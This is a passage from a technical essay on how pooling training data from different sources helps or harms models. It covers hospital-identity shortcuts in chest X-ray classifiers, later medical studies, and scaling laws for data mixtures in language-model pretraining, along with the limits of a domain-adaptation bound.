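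Networks can easily identify which hospital an image came from. A network trained to do this could tell MIMIC and CheXpert images from NIH and PadChest images with 99.6 per cent accuracy, using only the central 8 by 8 pixels. When networks were trained only to find disease, a linear classifier could still identify the hospital almost perfectly from their internal features, even for hospitals absent from training. The same features gave only 70 to 80 per cent accuracy on the disease.

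To check whether the networks used this information, Compton and colleagues looked at which patients' accuracy rose and which patients' fell. Hospital identity alone gives the right answer for patients with the disease at the hospital where it is common and for patients without it at the other hospital. In 37 of the 47 tasks that got worse, accuracy rose for these patients and fell for the rest. This is good evidence that the networks used hospital identity, since learning better signs of disease should not lower accuracy for either set of patients. Compton and colleagues also point out that in 44 of the 47 tasks, the worst group was one for which hospital identity gives the wrong answer. That is weaker evidence, because the same was true in 48 of the 61 tasks that did not get worse.

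Extra data almost always helped with enlarged hearts but often did harm with pneumonia, even though the rates of both conditions vary widely between hospitals. Pneumonia is harder to see, so a network may gain more from identifying the hospital. For most diseases, the harm was also greater when the added hospital had a lower disease rate than the base hospital, as in the oedema example.

Balancing the disease rates removes the direct link between hospital and disease. Compton and colleagues did this by discarding X-rays, mostly of patients without the disease. Balancing improved on plain pooling in 45 of the 47 tasks that had got worse, but it beat training on the base hospital alone in only 33 of those. It lowered worst-group accuracy in 26 of the other 61 tasks, probably because it discards data.

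### Why the bound misses this harm

The terms of the bound do not predict these losses. Suppose half of the test patients come from each hospital and a classifier can separate the hospitals perfectly. The HΔH-divergence between the base hospital and this target is then 1. Adding the second hospital with equal weight reduces it to 0, so the mixture theorem suggests a large improvement.

Compton and colleagues cite earlier work by Zech and co-authors in which training on two hospitals raised average accuracy on a test set from both. The bound concerns the average error over both hospitals, which a small group of patients hardly affects. In PadChest, 1.2 per cent of patients have oedema, so a network that missed all of them would add only 0.6 percentage points to this average. Using hospital identity can lower the average error while raising the error for these patients, and no term of the bound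 separates the two effects.

One could bound the error for each group separately, but identifying the patients with oedema requires their diagnoses, and having those would make the bound unnecessary.

The distance between hospitals also does not show which pairs are risky. If a linear classifier can identify every hospital from the network's features, the distance is close to its maximum of 2 for all pairs, including those where pooling helped. The disease rates were more informative. A regression on the ratio of the two hospitals' rates and the type of disease produced fitted values that correlated at 0.57 with the actual changes in worst-group accuracy. Computing that ratio requires labels from both hospitals.

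### Later medical studies

*Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) reports a similar pattern in breast-cancer screening. Models trained only on the target collection did best on it, and their performance dropped with each of the two external datasets added. At a fixed threshold, sensitivity (the share of abnormal cases that the model flags) fell from about 0.66 to between 0.53 and 0.55, while specificity stayed about the same. The external data contained a higher share of abnormal images, so a model that could detect an image's origin would be less likely to flag images from the target collection.

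This shortcut is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the AUC fell too. Lowering every score from one collection by the same amount doesn't change the order of its patients, so its AUC stays the same. The study names domain shift and negative transfer (harm from dissimilar training data) as the main causes.

Two other studies from 2026 support the roles of sample size and target labels. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026) compared models trained on one hospital's records with models trained on records from several. Pooling gave only modest gains over training on all of a hospital's own data. It helped most clearly when local data were limited, as one would expect from the sampling term.

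*A Multisite Super Learner for Survival Prediction with Limited Target-Site Data* (2026) tested a method that combines prediction models from several sites. In simulations, the sites differed only in how patients' characteristics affected their risk, which is a change in the labelling rule, not the inputs. The method beat pooling when the sites differed moderately or strongly and it had a small labelled sample from the target site, but it did no better than pooling without that sample, which fits the impossibility proofs. At nine of ten target sites, the method roughly matched or beat pooling, and it did best where the training data contained a similar site.

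### Mixtures for language models

Developers of language models choose among much larger sources, such as web pages, computer code and books. A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. That token serves as the label, so the text needs no separate labeling. A developer with a sample of target text can therefore measure the target loss directly, without estimating a distance or guessing the joint error.

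Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, used this to choose the shares of seven text sources. They trained models with 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters on various mixtures, measured their losses and fitted a formula. Their simpler version, for a model with P parameters trained on T tokens, is

loss = E + 1 / Σⱼ Cⱼ αⱼ^(pⱼ) + A/P^a + B/T^b.

Here αⱼ is the share of source j, and the other letters are constants fitted for each target. The formula resembles the bound in how its terms respond to more data. Its last term shrinks, like the sampling term. Its second term, like the distance and joint error, depends on the mixture and remains however much text the model is trained on. Unlike the bound, though, the formula only describes measured losses and gives no guarantee.

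Shukor and colleagues used it to find two mixtures. One minimises the average loss over the seven sources, and the other minimises the loss on OpenHermes, a small, high-quality dataset that is not among them. The last column shows each source's share of the original collection.

| Source | For the average loss | For OpenHermes | Original share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (web pages) | 12.1% | 36.9% | 52.2% |
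| C4 (filtered web pages) | 25.1% | 27.8% | 26.7% |
| Stack Exchange | 17.9% | 13.5% | 3.3% |
| Wikipedia | 17.0% | 1.0% | 3.8% |
| arXiv papers | 9.6% | 9.4% | 4.6% |
| Books | 9.5% | 4.8% | 4.2% |
| GitHub code | 8.0% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

They then trained models with 7 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens of each mixture. Each model trained on a mixture chosen for a target had the lowest loss on that target, ahead of the models trained on equal shares and on the original shares. The model trained on the OpenHermes mixture also scored highest on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with 37 per cent correct. The mixture for the average loss reached 32 per cent, equal shares 30 and the original shares 25, which is the score expected from guessing.

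For OpenHermes, the formula gave Wikipedia a share of zero, which Shukor and colleagues raised to 1 per cent. The zero is weak evidence for a cut-off like the one in Theorem 4, because they fitted the formula to mixtures in which every source had at least a minimum share, such as 10 per cent, so zero is outside the range they tested. The zero also doesn't reflect scarce data, because the formula assumes an unlimited supply from every source.

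### What the bound implies when text is plentiful

When the supply of text is unlimited, the developer draws fresh tokens from each source in the chosen proportions. Each source's weight then equals its share of the sample, so W is 1 and the sampling term is the same for every mixture. The bound in Theorem 4 is therefore lowest when all the weight is on the source with the smallest gap, however much text the model sees.

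This is close to what happens when the target is one of the sources. Shukor and colleagues found that the best mixture for a single source usually consists almost entirely of that source. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, trained models on mixtures of German and English and measured their loss on German. When they had enough German text to avoid repeating any, a higher share of German gave a lower loss at every training length, so adding English did not help.

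The bound does less well when the target is a mixture of sources. When the target was the average loss over seven sources, the mixture in the table beat equal shares, even though equal shares match the target and make the distance in Theorem 5 zero. In a test with four sources, the predicted best mixture always differed from the target unless the target was a single source.

Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, offer an explanation. They assume that text sources share basic skills, such as grammar, and that each also requires its own rarer skills. The loss on source j is then approximately

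cⱼ xⱼ^(−bⱼ) + Kⱼ (Tαⱼ)^(−aⱼ) + Eⱼ.

In the first term, xⱼ is how far the model gets down its list of source j's skills. A model of limited size cannot learn everything, so raising one source's share leaves less room for skills from the others. The second term is noise from seeing too few examples of source j. The third is a loss that no model can avoid.

If only the first term mattered, the best training mixture would be the target mixture, because training would divide the model's capacity as the target requires. The noise term shifts the best mixture towards sources that are harder to learn. If two sources are equally important in the target, with a = ½ for both and K eight times as large for the second, the noise term alone is lowest when the second source supplies 80 per cent of the training text. The best mixture lies between that and equal shares.

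If anything, the bound disfavours hard sources, because a source on which every classifier makes many errors raises the mixture joint error γ_α in proportion to its weight. Dai and Zheng's formula predicted the losses of 64 models with a billion parameters each, trained on mixtures of 17 sources, with an average error of 1.5 per cent. The formula of Shukor and colleagues had an error of 2.2 per cent with seven times as many fitted constants.

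Text from a different distribution can even be better than the same amount of target text. *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?* (2026) proves this for a form of linear regression in which some features vary little in the target data and are therefore slow to learn. The model learns these features faster from a source in which they vary more. In one case covered by the theorem, the excess error falls as n^(−2/3) with n source examples and as n^(−1/2) with n target examples. Ignoring constants, the excess error after a million examples is 0.0001 with source data and 0.001 with target data. The bound cannot rank a source above the target, for the same reason that it could not account for hospital 73.

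### When target text is scarce

A limited supply of target text restores the trade-off that the bound describes. Sedova and colleagues trained models with 101 million to 805 million parameters in more than 2,000 runs, using scarce target text and unlimited generic English text. They had to repeat the target text to give it a larger share of the training mixture.

With only 50 million tokens of German, the best share of German was 9.5 per cent for the smallest model and 1.9 per cent for one with 539 million parameters, which was trained on about five times as much text. With unlimited German, the best share was 100 per cent. The best share of English therefore falls from over 90 per cent to zero as German text becomes plentiful, as expected from the weight rule.

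Both of the shares above amount to about 20 passes over the German text, so each German token counts about 20 times as much as an English one. Under Theorem 4, this ratio is ν/(ν − A), where A is the gap between English and German. It rises as the learner adds English text, because ν falls, and it is lower for a richer class. The best number of passes likewise grew with the length of training and was lower for larger models. But the ratio should also rise with the amount of German text, whereas the best number of passes fell. The bound has no term for training compute, and the fixed training length probably explains this mismatch. Twenty passes over a billion German tokens would take 20 billion tokens, twice what the smallest model was trained on in total.

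Another experiment by Sedova and colleagues more directly tests the choice between a small, similar source and a large, less similar one. They ranked web pages by how much they resembled a high-quality target set and mixed pages from one quality band with ordinary web text. When all bands had the same number of tokens, the most similar pages gave the lowest loss. When the bands kept their natural sizes, the top 1 per cent had only 26 million tokens. Its best loss after 30 billion tokens of training was 2.80, compared with 2.33 for pages between the 90th and 99th percentiles.

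The best band also depended on the amount of data. At first, pages from the 95th to 99th percentiles did best, but the broader band from the 90th to the 99th overtook them after about 5 billion tokens of training. With five times as much text in every band, the broader band took the lead at about 14 billion tokens. With ten times as much, the narrower band stayed ahead for all 30 billion. Less similar text became less useful as similar text became more plentiful, as in the earlier table of best weights for three sources.

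### Whether the best mixture changes with scale

Other experiments give different results on how much the best mixture depends on the amount of data when no source runs out. The formula of Shukor and colleagues above gives the same best mixture at every scale, but they also fitted a version in which the best mixture changes with scale. For models trained on text and images, that version predicts that documents mixing the two become less useful as training gets longer. But it predicted the losses of larger language models only slightly better, with an average error of 1.30 per cent compared with 1.39 for the simpler formula, and the mixtures from the two versions did about equally well in the tests with text and images.

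*Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) reports a larger effect, in which the ranking of text sources by importance in small experiments reversed when the amount of data rose tenfold. Dai and Zheng's formula also implies that, for a model of fixed size, the best mixture moves towards the target mixture as training gets longer, because the noise term shrinks.

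Theorem 4 cannot explain changes of this kind when all the text is fresh, but it applies when text must be repeated, and the amount of text then matters a great deal. Sedova and colleagues measured how much training a developer would waste by following a formula's recommended mixture instead of the best one. The median waste was 88 per cent of the training tokens for a formula that treats repeated tokens as new, and 26 per cent for their own formula, which gives each repetition less weight.

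### Where the proof stops applying

The comparisons with language models are only analogies, because the proof of the bound does not cover their loss, −ln p. One obstacle is that this loss has no upper limit, while Hoeffding's inequality requires a limited range. Mixing a little uniform guessing into the model's predictions easily removes this obstacle. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, mixing in 1 per cent limits the loss on any token to at most 15.4 and raises the average loss by no more than about 0.01.

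A more serious problem is that this loss does not satisfy the triangle inequality, which the proof needs. The natural distance for this loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss from predicting with one distribution when another is true. Suppose three distributions give the next word "the" a probability of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01, and divide the rest among the other words in the same proportions. The divergence is 0.51 when the second is used to predict and the first is true, and 0.14 when the third is used and the second is true. If the triangle inequality held, the divergence would be at most 0.65 when the third is used and the first is true, but it is 1.61. A model that predicts well on the source, where an intermediate model also does well, may therefore have a much higher loss on the target than the bound's argument would allow.

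Even without these problems, the sampling term would make the bound vacuous. If the VC dimension of a model with 7 billion parameters were only 7 billion, the term in Theorem 4 would be 6.3 with 150 billion independent examples.

The bound also has a single target, whereas one language model is used for many. In the experiments of Sedova and colleagues, the supply of German text grew from 50 million to a billion tokens, and the best share of German in the training mix grew with it. The smallest model's average score on seven German tests rose from 37.2 to 38.6 per cent, but its score on the English versions fell from 43.7 to 39.7 per cent. A developer can define the target as a weighted average of several kinds of text, as Shukor and colleagues do, but someone has to choose the weights. A low average loss can also hide a high loss on one kind of text, just as average accuracy hid the missed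 diagnoses in the X-ray study.
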